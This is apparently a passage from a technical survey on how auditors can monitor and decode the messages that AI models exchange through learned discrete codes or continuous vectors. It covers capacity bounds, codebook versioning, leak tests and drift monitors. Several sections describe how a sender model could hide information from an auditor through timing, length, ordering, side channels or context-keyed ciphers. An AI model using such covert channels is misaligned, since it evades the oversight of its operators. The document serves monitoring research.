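Developers can also produce discrete messages without a single learned list of vectors. The log then looks different, and so does what an auditor needs in order to decode it. For the vector (0.8, 0.3):

| Method | Entry in the log | Needed to decode it |
|---|---|---|
| Vector quantisation | 2 | The codebook |
| Gumbel-softmax | One symbol number | The receiver's table of vectors for the symbols |
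| Residual quantisation, two stages | 2, 2 | Both codebooks, in the right order |
| Finite scalar quantisation, three levels | 1, 0 | The number of levels and the rounding rule |

**Gumbel-softmax** does not measure distances. Van den Oord and colleagues credit it to two papers from 2016, one by Jang, Gu and Poole and one by Maddison, Mnih and Teh. The sender computes a score for each symbol, and the software adds random noise to the scores and turns them into shares that add up to one:

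share of symbol i = exp((scoreᵢ + noiseᵢ)/τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all symbols)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Suppose four symbols have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 after noise is added. At τ = 1, their shares are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. At τ = 0.1, the first symbol has more than 99.9 per cent. The shares change smoothly, so gradients can pass through them. Developers lower τ during training until the output is close to a single symbol.

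After training, the sender can transmit only the number of the top symbol, which gives the auditor the same kind of log as vector quantisation. But switching from mixtures to single symbols can hurt performance. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) found worse results when the mixtures in training stayed too far from single symbols. Training with single symbols in the forward pass and a straight-through estimator for the gradients kept the whole codebook in use.

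**Residual quantisation** uses several codes for one vector. Lu and colleagues give the example of SoundStream, an audio compressor that Zeghidour and colleagues introduced in 2021. After the usual lookup, the software subtracts the chosen entry from z and quantises the remainder with another codebook. For (0.8, 0.3), the remainder after code 2 is (−0.2, 0.3). Suppose the other codebook contains (0, 0), (−0.2, 0.2), (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.2). The second entry is nearest, so the message is "2, 2" and the receiver adds the two chosen entries to get (0.8, 0.2). The squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.01.

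The other invoice, (0.6, 0.4), leaves a remainder of (−0.4, 0.4) and becomes "2, 3", so both the receiver and the auditor can now tell the two invoices apart. The auditor has more to interpret, though, because the second number is a correction to the first, and the same correction may matter a great deal after code 2 and not at all after code 4. Two codebooks with four entries each give 16 pairs to tabulate, but with 1,024 entries each they give more than a million, most of which would appear too rarely in a log to study.

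**Finite scalar quantisation** has no learned codebook. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) proposed reducing each vector to a few numbers, typically fewer than ten, and rounding each one to a small set of fixed values. In the version that *ToneUnit* (2024) describes for speech, the function tanh first squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. With three levels, the method then rounds each result to −1, 0 or 1. For example, tanh turns (0.8, 0.3) into about (0.66, 0.29), which rounds to (1, 0). Two numbers with three levels each allow nine codes, and three such numbers allow 27.

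The grid is fixed, so an auditor can't lose the table and no reset can change it. Codes are also visibly related. The codes (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ in one coordinate, whereas codes 17 and 18 in a learned codebook may have nothing in common. But the network that produces the numbers before rounding is still learned, so the auditor has to find out what a 1 in the first position corresponds to, and retraining can change the answer.

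Mentzer and colleagues report that finite scalar quantisation gives competitive results without codebook collapse, and *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, also describes the method as simple and free of collapse. However, its fixed grid loses some detail. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, where every method had the same image encoder and the same number of codes, finite scalar quantisation used all its codes but had an average squared error of 0.272, compared with 0.201 for the best learned codebook. A fixed grid also doesn't guarantee full usage, since a related grid method that keeps only the sign of each number used 29.8 per cent of its codes.

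### Turning codes into messages

One code is rarely enough for a message, so developers send sequences of codes. In *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) cut the sender's vector into equal pieces, quantised each piece with the same codebook and rejoined the results on the receiver's side. They settled on 32 pieces. With a 512-entry codebook, a message of that length is at most 288 bits long.

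The auditor's dictionary is more complicated when codes are sent in a sequence. Code 17 gives the same vector in positions 3 and 20, but the vector enters a different part of the receiver's input and may have a different effect. A code's meaning can also depend on the neighbouring codes. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an encoder and decoder could make every code's meaning depend on the codes before it, in which case a table of single codes would miss much of the content.

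The sender and receiver also need the same codebook if they exchange only index numbers. Chen and colleagues trained ten agents on the same pictures of handwritten digits, and each agent developed a different codebook. When they paired agents that had trained separately, they quantised each message with the sender's codebook and gave the resulting vectors to the receiver's decoder. If they had sent only the index numbers, every receiver would have needed a copy of every sender's codebook, and so would an auditor.

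In tests of this arrangement on three sets of images, messages of 32 codes led to average losses 3.7 to 32.1 per cent lower than vectors from a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input without quantising. But vectors from a variational autoencoder, which are also continuous, did better than the codes, so the results don't show that codes suit unfamiliar agents better than vectors in general.

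*AI Mother Tongue* avoids the mismatch by giving both agents the same trained VQ-VAE. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* adds the codes to a language model's vocabulary and uses small trained networks to convert the codebook vectors to the length the model uses. The model then predicts the next code just as it predicts the next word. A sender could use the same method for messages, and ordinary token-logging software would record them.

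### Keeping old logs decodable

Reading a log of codes correctly requires the codebook that was used to write it. Suppose the developers retrain the accounts system in June, and the new codebook has the same four vectors in a different order, with (0, 1) second and (1, 0) third. Anyone who decodes the March log with the June codebook will read every mismatch as an unfamiliar supplier, and nothing in the log will reveal the error.

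To prevent this, an operator can store an identifier for the codebook with every message. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, works well because any change to the file changes the hash. The operator also has to keep each codebook for as long as the logs that depend on it, which takes little storage. A codebook of 32 entries with 4,096 numbers each takes about half a megabyte at four bytes per number. One the size of *InsightTok*'s takes about 17 megabytes, still far less than the key-value cache for a single invoice file.

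The codebook should also stay fixed while the system is in use. Moving averages and resets should happen only during training, since the codebook would otherwise need a new version after every change. If the developers need more codes later, they can add rows at the end and retire old numbers instead of reusing them. The identifier has to cover all the codebooks and their order for residual quantisation, and the levels and the rounding rule for finite scalar quantisation.

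The right codebook recovers the vector the receiver got, but retraining the sender or receiver can change what a code means even if the codebook stays the same. The operator therefore also needs to record the versions of both models.

### Channels that only look discrete

A log of codes is a complete record of the message only if nothing else passes from the sender to the receiver. This condition fails if, for example, a soft quantiser used in training is left in place afterwards. A soft quantiser passes on a blend of all the codebook entries, with nearer entries given more weight. If the weights are proportional to exp(−squared distance), the invoice vectors (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) become about (0.65, 0.40) and (0.55, 0.45). Entry 2 is still the nearest entry to both blends, so software that logs the nearest code would record "2" twice, although the receiver got two different vectors and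 could respond differently to each.

When van den Oord and colleagues tried to train from scratch with a method that starts by blending symbols and gradually shifts to single ones, the decoder always learned to invert the blending, so no quantisation took place. Relaxation is harmless if the developers remove it before the system goes into use. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, the decoder starts by training on both the original and the quantised vectors. The weight on the originals falls from 1 to 0 over the first pass through the data, and the developers then stop using them. But a model trained on mixtures can get worse when it has to use single symbols, which gives developers a reason to leave the soft version running.

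The other way is to pass the unquantised vector along a separate route. In *AI Mother Tongue*, the equation for the receiving agent's decisions includes both the sender's codes and z, the encoder's continuous description of the image. Elsewhere, the paper describes the receiver as observing only the codes. If the equation is right and both agents are processing the same image, the receiver could get the sender's information without using the codes. An auditor would have to examine the program to find out which account is correct.

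With white-box access, an auditor can test for both problems by changing the sender's vector without changing its code. The auditor replaces (0.8, 0.3) with (0.6, 0.4), which also has code 2, and keeps everything else fixed, including any random seed. The receiver's output should stay exactly the same if the channel is truly discrete. If it changes, some continuous information is getting through.

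The test can also detect a slight leak from the straight-through formula. Computers round their arithmetic, so z + (eₖ − z) can differ from eₖ in the last digit, and the difference depends on z. A developer can remove this leak by dropping the formula after training and sending only the index, which the receiver uses to look up the vector.

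## What theory says about auditing each kind of channel

If the receiver gets only code numbers, an auditor can calculate the maximum amount of information a message could contain before reading any logs. This is much harder for vectors, and most of the theoretical case for codes depends on that difference.

### The capacity of a code message

Suppose each message has L symbols, and the sender picks each one from K codes. There are K choices for the first symbol, K for the second and so on, which makes Kᴸ possible messages. The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number:

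capacity = log₂(Kᴸ) = L log₂ K

Two symbols from 32 codes carry at most 2 × 5 = 10 bits and allow 1,024 messages. An auditor could send each one to the receiver in the accounts department and record what it does. Eight symbols from 1,024 codes carry at most 8 × 10 = 80 bits, still well below the limit for the English sentence about the invoice. But they allow 2⁸⁰ messages, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and testing a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

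Testing all 1,024 messages covers only one message history, because the receiver may keep earlier messages in its context. If its response depends on the last eight two-symbol messages, there are 1,024⁸ histories to test, which is 2⁸⁰ again. To keep the test manageable, an operator has to clear the receiver's context after each invoice.

The bound applies to any sender, including one that has learned to hide information, because it doesn't depend on what the codes mean. However, it counts only the choice of symbols, and a sender may have other choices:

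- **Length.** If a message can have anything from zero to ten symbols from a two-code list, there are 2,047 possible messages instead of 1,024, which adds almost a bit.
- **Timing.** A sender that can choose the second within a minute at which it transmits gains up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits.
- **Order.** Twenty invoices can go out in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, which is worth up to 61 bits per batch.
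- **Side channels.** A shared folder, or an unquantised vector that reaches the receiver by another route, has its own capacity on top.

The operator can close off the first three by padding every message to the same length, releasing messages on a schedule and letting other software set the order. The operator has to search for side channels separately.

### Fifteen bits against forty thousand

Vectors seem to have a vastly higher capacity than text. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, compare a token, at about 15 bits, with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each:

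2,560 × 16 = 40,960 bits

They call this a bandwidth gap of about 2,700 to one. Liu's survey gives similar figures, although its stated assumptions of at least 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would make the hidden state at least 131,072 bits.

The comparison is misleading because 15 bits is the most information that a choice among about 33,000 tokens can convey, while 40,960 bits is the amount of memory the hidden state takes up. The hidden state could convey that many bits only if the sender could produce every possible bit pattern and the receiver could tell them all apart.

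The sender's input often prevents a hidden state from carrying 40,960 bits. Without added randomness, a hidden state is a fixed function of the text the model has processed. A 20-token prompt, at up to 17 bits per token, can lead to at most 2³⁴⁰ different hidden states, so the state contains no more than 340 bits of information about the prompt, however many numbers it has. The sender would need to process about 2,400 tokens before its hidden state could carry 40,960 bits, even in principle.

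The receiver imposes another limit, since two vectors that differ only in their last digits will usually lead to the same output. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, therefore count distinguishable values instead of stored bits. For m vectors, each with d effective numbers that can take B distinguishable values:

capacity = m × d × log₂ B

By this formula, 17 numbers with two distinguishable values each can carry as much information as one token from a vocabulary of 131,072. A vector with 100 effective numbers and four distinguishable values for each would carry 200 bits. The formula assumes that every combination of values can occur, and applying it to a real pair of models requires finding d and B. Liu and colleagues add that the usable information depends on how well one model encodes it and how well the other can use it.

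An experiment gives a better idea of how much information a vector can carry in practice. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one vector in front of a frozen language model's input. They adjusted the vector's numbers until the model could reproduce a chosen text with more than 99 per cent of the tokens correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector of 4,096 numbers was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book. The model could have predicted much of that text without the vector, so they also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty. The reduction was about 4,866 bits for the book text and a similar 4,541 bits for random words.

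At 16-bit precision, the vector takes up 65,536 bits, so the model used about 7 per cent of the storage. The vector carried nearly 290 times as much information as a single token can. If the model had used all of the storage, the ratio would have been almost 3,900.

For an auditor, 4,866 bits is still a lot, since a single vector could contain the invoice, the purchase order and a covering letter. An ordinary sender will probably convey much less. Kuratov and colleagues had to search for a suitable vector for each text, and they note that existing compressors usually fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. But 4,866 bits is only what one search method achieved, and a sender that has learned to hide information might exceed it.

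Extra capacity may also go unused. Zhang and Emu cite work by Li, An and Du in which compressed caches matched or outperformed full ones on several benchmarks.

### Counting codes and estimating what they reveal

A discrete channel can send exactly the same code for different inputs. Liu, whose experiments use a video model, argues that a shared code is therefore a testable claim that the inputs are alike in some respect. Continuous hidden states from different inputs, such as two invoices, will almost never match exactly, so an auditor first has to decide how close they must be to count as a match.

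The auditor could instead run a copy of the vectors through a quantiser and log the codes, which is roughly what Liu does. But if the receiver still gets the original vectors, the log is only a summary of the messages, as it would be with a soft quantiser.

When the receiver gets nothing but codes, the auditor can measure how closely they go with its behaviour. The usual measure is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another:

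I(C; A) = Σ p(c, a) log₂ [p(c, a) / (p(c) p(a))]

Here p(c, a) is the share of cases with code c and action a, while p(c) and p(a) are the overall shares of that code and that action. Suppose code 1 always goes with "pay", code 2 always goes with "hold", and each code appears on half the invoices. Each of the two pairs contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the codes carry one bit of information about the action. If codes and actions were unrelated, the result would be zero.

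Estimates from a finite log come out too high, because chance produces some apparent links. With r codes, s actions and N records, the excess is about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. For 32 codes, four actions and 1,000 invoices, that is only 0.07 bits. The same log would be nearly useless for the 1,024 possible two-symbol messages. Many would appear just once, each with a single action, so the table would show a strong link even if none existed.

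Vectors are much harder to measure. Calculating the entropy, or average information, of real-valued vectors requires numerical integration over every dimension, according to *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025). If the auditor divides each of 2,560 dimensions into ten intervals, there are 10²⁵⁶⁰ cells in total.

Cho and colleagues get around this problem by making the vectors discrete. They train a network to convert each hidden state into a string of ones and zeros, then add up the entropies of the separate digits. The estimates were accurate on artificial data with a known entropy. In Llama 3.2-1B, the entropy at a given layer rose with the length of the text and then levelled off, which they interpret as a fixed bandwidth for that layer. But the method measures only the information that survives the conversion,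 and a receiver of the original vectors could respond to information that was lost.

Measuring a channel's information also has a statistical limit that a better algorithm can't remove. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information, estimated from N samples without assumptions about the distribution, can't be larger than the order of ln N. The number of samples therefore has to grow exponentially with the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) points out. Confirming that a channel carries 10 bits takes on the order of a thousand samples. Confirming 80 bits would take about 2⁸⁰, and confirming 4,866 bits is impossible in practice.

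This limit also applies to codes, which means long code messages are no easier to measure than vectors. Short ones are easier because their capacity sets a low upper bound on the result before anyone collects data.

Codes have a smaller advantage when the auditor can name the fact in advance. Identifying which of four actions the receiver will take requires at most two bits, and a probe can estimate how much of that information a vector reveals. Zhang and Emu similarly test whether a message reveals if the sender's own answer was correct, and they treat the result as a lower bound.

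Codes have a clearer advantage over vectors in letting an auditor measure how much remains unexplained. Suppose the code log has an entropy of 3 bits per invoice and the action accounts for 1.5 of them. The other 1.5 bits may be noise or information about something else, but the auditor knows how much there is. An auditor who uses a probe on a vector doesn't know how much information the probe leaves unexplained.

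### Monitoring for a change in use

The simplest monitor compares how often each code appears in two periods. Suppose that in March the sender uses codes 1 and 2 equally and never uses 3 or 4, and in June it uses all four equally. The frequencies are:

P = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and Q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are by comparing each with their average, M = (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125):

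D(P‖M) = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.375) = 0.415

D(Q‖M) = 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.375) + 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.125) = 0.208

divergence = (0.415 + 0.208)/2 = 0.31 bits

The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two periods have no codes in common. For vectors, an auditor would first have to estimate the two distributions, which is again difficult because there are too many dimensions.

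An alarm threshold has to allow for chance differences between samples. If a sender uses 32 codes evenly and nothing changes, two samples of 100 messages will still differ by about 0.11 bits on average. With 1,000 messages in each sample, the average difference falls to about 0.01 bits.

A large divergence may also come from the invoices instead of the models, for example because the department has taken on several new suppliers. To separate the two causes, the auditor can run a fixed set of test invoices through the sender after every update. If the sender is deterministic, any change in the codes for these invoices comes from a change in the sender or the codebook.

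Some changes leave the counts exactly as they were. Suppose codes 1 and 2 are equally frequent and exchange meanings between March and June:

| Code and action | Cases in March | Cases in June |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1, pay | 500 | 0 |
| Code 1, hold | 0 | 500 |
| Code 2, pay | 0 | 500 |
| Code 2, hold | 500 | 0 |

Each code still appears 500 times, so the divergence between the code frequencies is zero. The mutual information is also unchanged, because each code still determines the action and so carries one bit of information about it. The auditor can detect the exchange only by comparing the full table of codes and actions, where the divergence is 1 bit, the highest possible.

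The table should also include what the sender had processed. If the sender and receiver both switched, the department still paid the right invoices and only the auditor's dictionary is out of date. If only the sender switched, the department paid the June invoices that should have gone on hold. A table of only codes and actions would look normal in that case, because the receiver still responds to each code as before.

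### When the table misses the meaning

One objection is that codes get their meaning from context, so a table like this one shows what they mean only if it includes that context.

Suppose a message has two symbols, each either code 1 or code 2. The receiver pays if they match and holds if they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. In either position, each code goes with "pay" half the time, so tables of single codes would show no link with the action, even though the pair determines it completely. A table of pairs would reveal the rule. With 32 codes, that table needs 1,024 rows. For messages of eight symbols drawn from 1,024 codes, a table of whole messages would need about 10^24 rows, more than any log could fill.

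A code's meaning may also depend on context outside the message. If both models know the invoice number, code 1 could mean "pay" on even-numbered invoices and "hold" on odd ones, with code 2 meaning the reverse. This is a simple cipher with the invoice number as the key. If odd and even numbers are equally common, an auditor who tabulates codes against actions will find no pattern until they separate odd invoices from even ones. Swapping one code for the other on a single invoice would still reveal that the code affects the receiver. The capacity limit also applies, because a choice between two codes carries at most one bit whatever the key.

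### Narrow continuous channels

Another objection is that much of the advantage comes from low capacity, which a continuous channel can have too. Software could add random noise to the sender's numbers before they reach the receiver. If a number has variance S and the noise is Gaussian with variance N, Claude Shannon's formula gives the most that the number can carry, averaged over many messages:

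½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

When the noise is as strong as the signal, each number carries at most half a bit. Ten such numbers carry at most 5 bits, the same as one symbol chosen from 32 codes. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers would carry up to 1,280 bits with equally strong noise. Reducing that to the 15 bits of a token would require noise with about 120 times the variance of the signal.

For this limit to hold, the software has to cap the size of the sender's numbers, because training could otherwise make them large enough to drown out the noise. The noise also has to be unpredictable to both models.

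Sending fewer numbers is less reliable. A single 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values, 64 times the 1,024 messages that two codes allow.

A noisy channel can thus have the same capacity as a code channel, but its messages still won't repeat exactly. The auditor knows the upper limit on how much information could pass unnoticed, but has no simple table of symbols to count.

### Finite symbols, low rate and readable meaning

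These examples make it possible to separate three properties that the debate often treats as one:

| Message about the invoice | Finite symbols? | Most it can carry | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four words: pay, hold, reject, refer | Yes | 2 bits | Yes |
| The English sentence | Yes | 300 to 340 bits | Yes |
| Two learned codes from 32 | Yes | 10 bits | No |
| 1,000 learned codes from 32 | Yes | 5,000 bits | No |
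| Ten numbers with equally strong noise | No | 5 bits on average | No |
| One 32-bit number labelled "overcharge in pounds" | No | 32 bits | Yes |

If a channel uses a finite set of symbols, an auditor can keep a short, exact record of the messages and count how often each one recurs. A low rate limits how much information could pass unnoticed, and if the set of symbols is also finite, testing every possible message can be feasible. If the messages are readable, a person can understand even a new one, which a table of past messages would not help explain.

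Comparing learned codes with ordinary hidden states changes the first two properties at once. If the codes are easier to monitor, that may be because they carry less information. A fairer comparison would include a noisy continuous channel with the same capacity as the codes.

Keeping a channel's rate low can make its messages harder to read. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studies notes that a language model must later read back. The information-theoretic thresholds for its benchmark were 110 to 281 bits, which fit in 7 to 17 tokens. In practice, the most compact English wording that the model could still decode took about 20 tokens per item of information. A compact code took about 10.5 tokens per item, but the model decoded it less reliably.

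At 17 bits per token, 20 tokens can carry up to 340 bits. An auditor who insists on plain English may therefore get a message that is clear on the surface but has far more room for hidden content. The list of four words avoids this problem, but only because somebody knew in advance everything the sender would need to say.

### Generalisation and noise

Codes might also make the receiver more predictable. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical argument for this, but for modules inside a single network rather than separate models. The method splits each vector passed between modules into segments and quantises them with one shared codebook, much as Chen and colleagues later did with messages between agents.

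They consider any score that depends on the message, such as the receiver's error, and that never exceeds α in size. For each possible message, they compare its contribution to the average score over n examples with its true contribution over all cases. In the notation used above, with L symbols from K codes, the difference is at most this for every message at once, with probability 1 − δ:

α √[(L ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

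For ordinary vectors of m numbers, they divide the space of possible vectors into small regions and get a larger bound for each region:

α √[(m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n] + ςR/√n

R is the greatest length a vector can have, and ς reflects how fast the score can change as the vector changes.

The paper's illustration uses 15 symbols from 30 codes and a vector of about 100,000 numbers. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound for codes is 0.052α. The first term of the bound for vectors is 7.7α, which guarantees nothing because the difference can't exceed 2α. Reducing that term to 0.052α would take about 300 million examples.

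Both results assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. They also assume a fixed codebook, although an appendix extends the analysis to learned ones. Only the result for vectors requires limits on the vectors' length and on how fast the score changes. However, the result for codes concerns the score after quantisation, so it doesn't account for any accuracy lost in quantisation.

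Most of the improvement comes from the low rate. L ln K is the capacity, L log₂ K, in nats rather than bits, so long enough code messages would lose the advantage. A much better bound than this worst case might also hold for vectors that stay in a small part of the space.

The missing second term is a benefit of finite symbols. Noise that leaves a vector inside its region doesn't change the code, which Liu and colleagues call robustness to noise. If the vector is near the edge of its region, even a little noise can change the code.

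Codes generally improved results in the paper's experiments. On questions about the relation between two shapes in a picture, a transformer scored 76.0 per cent without codes, 80.5 per cent with one segment per vector and 88.0 per cent with eight. The one-segment results varied much more between runs. For predicting movement, the average was higher with codes in all eight Atari games. The paper calls the improvement significant in six games, but only five of its published p-values are below 0.05, and one is 0.69.

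Many of these experiments tested the networks on data unlike their training data, whereas the theorems assume that both come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks where the modules' messages could be described in discrete terms, which favours codes. They acknowledge that quantisation can limit what a network can express, and they suggest combining discrete and continuous communication.

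An auditor can use the same mathematics to work out how far to trust a table of messages and actions. With 10,000 invoices and 1,024 possible messages, the auditor can estimate, for each message, the share of all invoices that had that message and were then paid. With 95 per cent confidence, every estimate will be within 2.3 percentage points of the true share. But if the sender uses all the messages evenly, each one accounts for only 0.1 per cent of invoices, so the margin of error is far larger than the shares being measured. A message that appears once a year could make the receiver pay an invoice it should hold, with almost no effect on the averages. The auditor can find such a message by trying all 1,024 on the receiver, but if there were 2⁸⁰ possible messages, the auditor would be unlikely ever to try that one.

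## Experiments with small agents that learn their own codes

A capacity formula gives the number of messages a channel allows, but not whether agents will use their codes for facts that an auditor would think to tabulate. Researchers have studied this question mostly in games between two small neural networks that start without a shared language.

### The referential game

The usual design, the referential game, goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work on convention. A round has four steps:

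1. The software draws several candidate objects at random and makes one of them the target.
2. The sender gets the target and produces a message.
3. The receiver gets the message and all the candidates, computes a score for each candidate and picks the highest.
4. The training software adjusts both networks so that the right pick becomes more likely.

The researchers don't tell either network what a symbol should mean. If the task used invoices, the sender would see one invoice and the receiver would have to use the sender's symbols to pick it out of four.

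Researchers can run controlled tests of what the symbols in these games mean because they usually build the objects from a known list of attributes, such as colour, shape and style, and can compare every symbol with every attribute. They can also hold back some combinations from training. If the agents have trained on red triangles and blue squares, testing them on a blue triangle will show whether they have symbols for "blue" and "triangle" or only for whole objects.

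Such an experiment measures both task success, which is how often the receiver picks the right object, and interpretation, which is how well an outsider can match the symbols to facts about the object. The two can differ widely. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, point out that a continuous channel can make the game trivial. If both agents encode objects in the same way, the sender can transmit its encoding of the target. The receiver then gets a perfect score by finding the candidate with the same numbers, even though the sender hasn't described the object.

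### Early experiments, 2016 to 2018

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the basic problem of training agents to send discrete messages. A useful message earns no reward until the receiver can interpret it, and the receiver can't learn to interpret it until the sender uses it consistently, so trial and error rarely gets the sending and the interpreting right at the same time.

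Their method, DIAL, uses continuous messages during training and discrete ones afterwards. In training, the software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the sender's number m, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and passes it on. Gradients can flow back through this connection, so the sender learns how each message should have differed. After training, the software sends 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

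The noise prepares the agents for the switch to one-bit messages. If m is 1, the noise flips its sign about 31 per cent of the time, but if m is 6, this happens about once in 740 messages. To communicate reliably, a sender therefore learns to produce large positive or negative numbers, which lose little when the software reduces them to one bit. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for good performance, and they report that their methods solved the benchmark tasks, which included a riddle about a hundred prisoners. They measured only task success, by comparing the agents' reward with the best possible for a player who knows the full state of the game.

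Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked at the symbols themselves. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent has the object. A questioning agent has a task, such as "colour and shape", and must name those two attributes after two rounds of one-symbol questions and answers. The agents reached near-perfect reward on their training objects in all three versions of the game:

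| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Possible pairs of answers | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 4,096 | The answerer mostly ignores the questions and gives each object its own pairs of symbols |
| 3 | 12 | 144 | The first question conveys the task, and the two answers mean something only as a pair |
| 3 | 4, and the answerer has no memory | 16 | Each question symbol stands for an attribute, and each answer for one value of it |

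When the agents had 64 symbols, the pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a filled red triangle. The agents had in effect memorised a list of objects, and their success rate on unseen objects fell to 25.6 per cent. Guessing would get both attributes right about 6 per cent of the time.

The middle version is the most surprising, because three question symbols and twelve answer symbols are exactly enough to give each attribute and each value its own symbol. The agents developed a different scheme, which worked just as well on the training objects but which Kottur and colleagues found very hard to interpret.

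The last version limited the answerer to sixteen pairs of replies, just enough for the sixteen possible answers to any task. Kottur and colleagues also wiped the answerer's memory between rounds, so it could no longer give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An auditor still needs the question as well as the answer, because the same four symbols stand for colours, shapes or styles depending on what the questioner asked.

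The test of unseen objects was small. According to *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), it used 12 of the 64 objects, or 72 of the 384 combinations of object and task. But the main finding doesn't depend on that test. All three versions used discrete symbols and succeeded in training, but only the most restricted one produced a code that a person could write down as a short dictionary.

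Bouchacourt and Baroni's *How agents see things* (2018) compared two agents' internal representations in games that use pictures, both with each other and with the concepts the pictures showed. The agents' representations agreed almost perfectly with each other but did not capture the objects' conceptual properties. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) explains that the alternative to capturing such properties is relying on low-level pixel information. It adds that most such models, unlike its own, get their object representations from a fixed, pre-trained vision network, so they can't show how communication and perception shape each other.

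In the accounts department, code 17 might therefore correspond to a dark scan or a logo in the top corner. If one supplier overcharges and sends dark scans, the auditor's table would show a strong link between code 17 and overcharging, but the link would disappear if the supplier bought a new scanner that made lighter scans.

### Signalling and listening

A symbol can also match a fact perfectly and still have no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore split communication into two conditions:

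- **Positive signalling:** the sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or on what it is about to do.
- **Positive listening:** at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour, compared with what it would do if it got a string of zeros instead.

A table of codes against invoices measures signalling but can't detect listening. Even if the sender's codes perfectly match the receiver's actions, that may be only because both models processed the same invoice.

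Removing the channel and retraining the agents also doesn't prove that they used it to communicate. In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain that the channel adds network capacity, which may help the agents learn even if they never communicate through it. The agents' success can therefore fall without the channel even if they weren't using its messages. Citing Lowe and colleagues, Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that only a high causal influence of the messages on the receiver shows that the receiver is listening.

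A receiver that responds to code 17 and ignores the other 31 codes still meets the definition of positive listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls the definition a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version. The string of zeros is also an awkward baseline for a learned codebook because it may not match any entry, so a receiver may react to it only because it is unfamiliar. Replacing one valid code with another, as in the swap tests described earlier, avoids that problem.

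### How a score can mislead

Researchers often summarize how orderly a code is with a single number called topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, the researcher counts how many attributes differ between the objects and how many positions differ between their messages. The score is the correlation between these two sets of counts. It is 1 when the counts rise together perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

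Suppose the invoices differ in only two respects, and four different senders each describe them with two symbols:

| Invoice | Sender A | Sender B | Sender C | Sender D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount, known supplier | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Right amount, new supplier | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Overcharge, known supplier | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Overcharge, new supplier | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
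| **Topographic similarity** | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Best possible success in picking from all four** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Sender A uses the first position for the amount and the second for the supplier. Sender B does the same but swaps the meanings of the symbols in the first position, so it also scores 1.0. If retraining turned sender A into sender B, the score wouldn't change, but an auditor using the old dictionary would read every overcharge as a correct amount.

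Sender C's messages always identify the invoice, but it has the lowest score. Across the six pairs of invoices, the attributes differ by 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the messages by 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, which gives a correlation of −0.5. Yet the rule is simple. The first symbol gives the amount, and the second is 1 when the invoice is normal in both respects or unusual in both. Sender D scores 0.5, even though it leaves out the supplier and the receiver always has to guess between two invoices.

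Topographic similarity didn't track accuracy well in trained agents either. Carmeli and colleagues found this, as two earlier groups had, so they didn't report the measure for their 2022 experiments.

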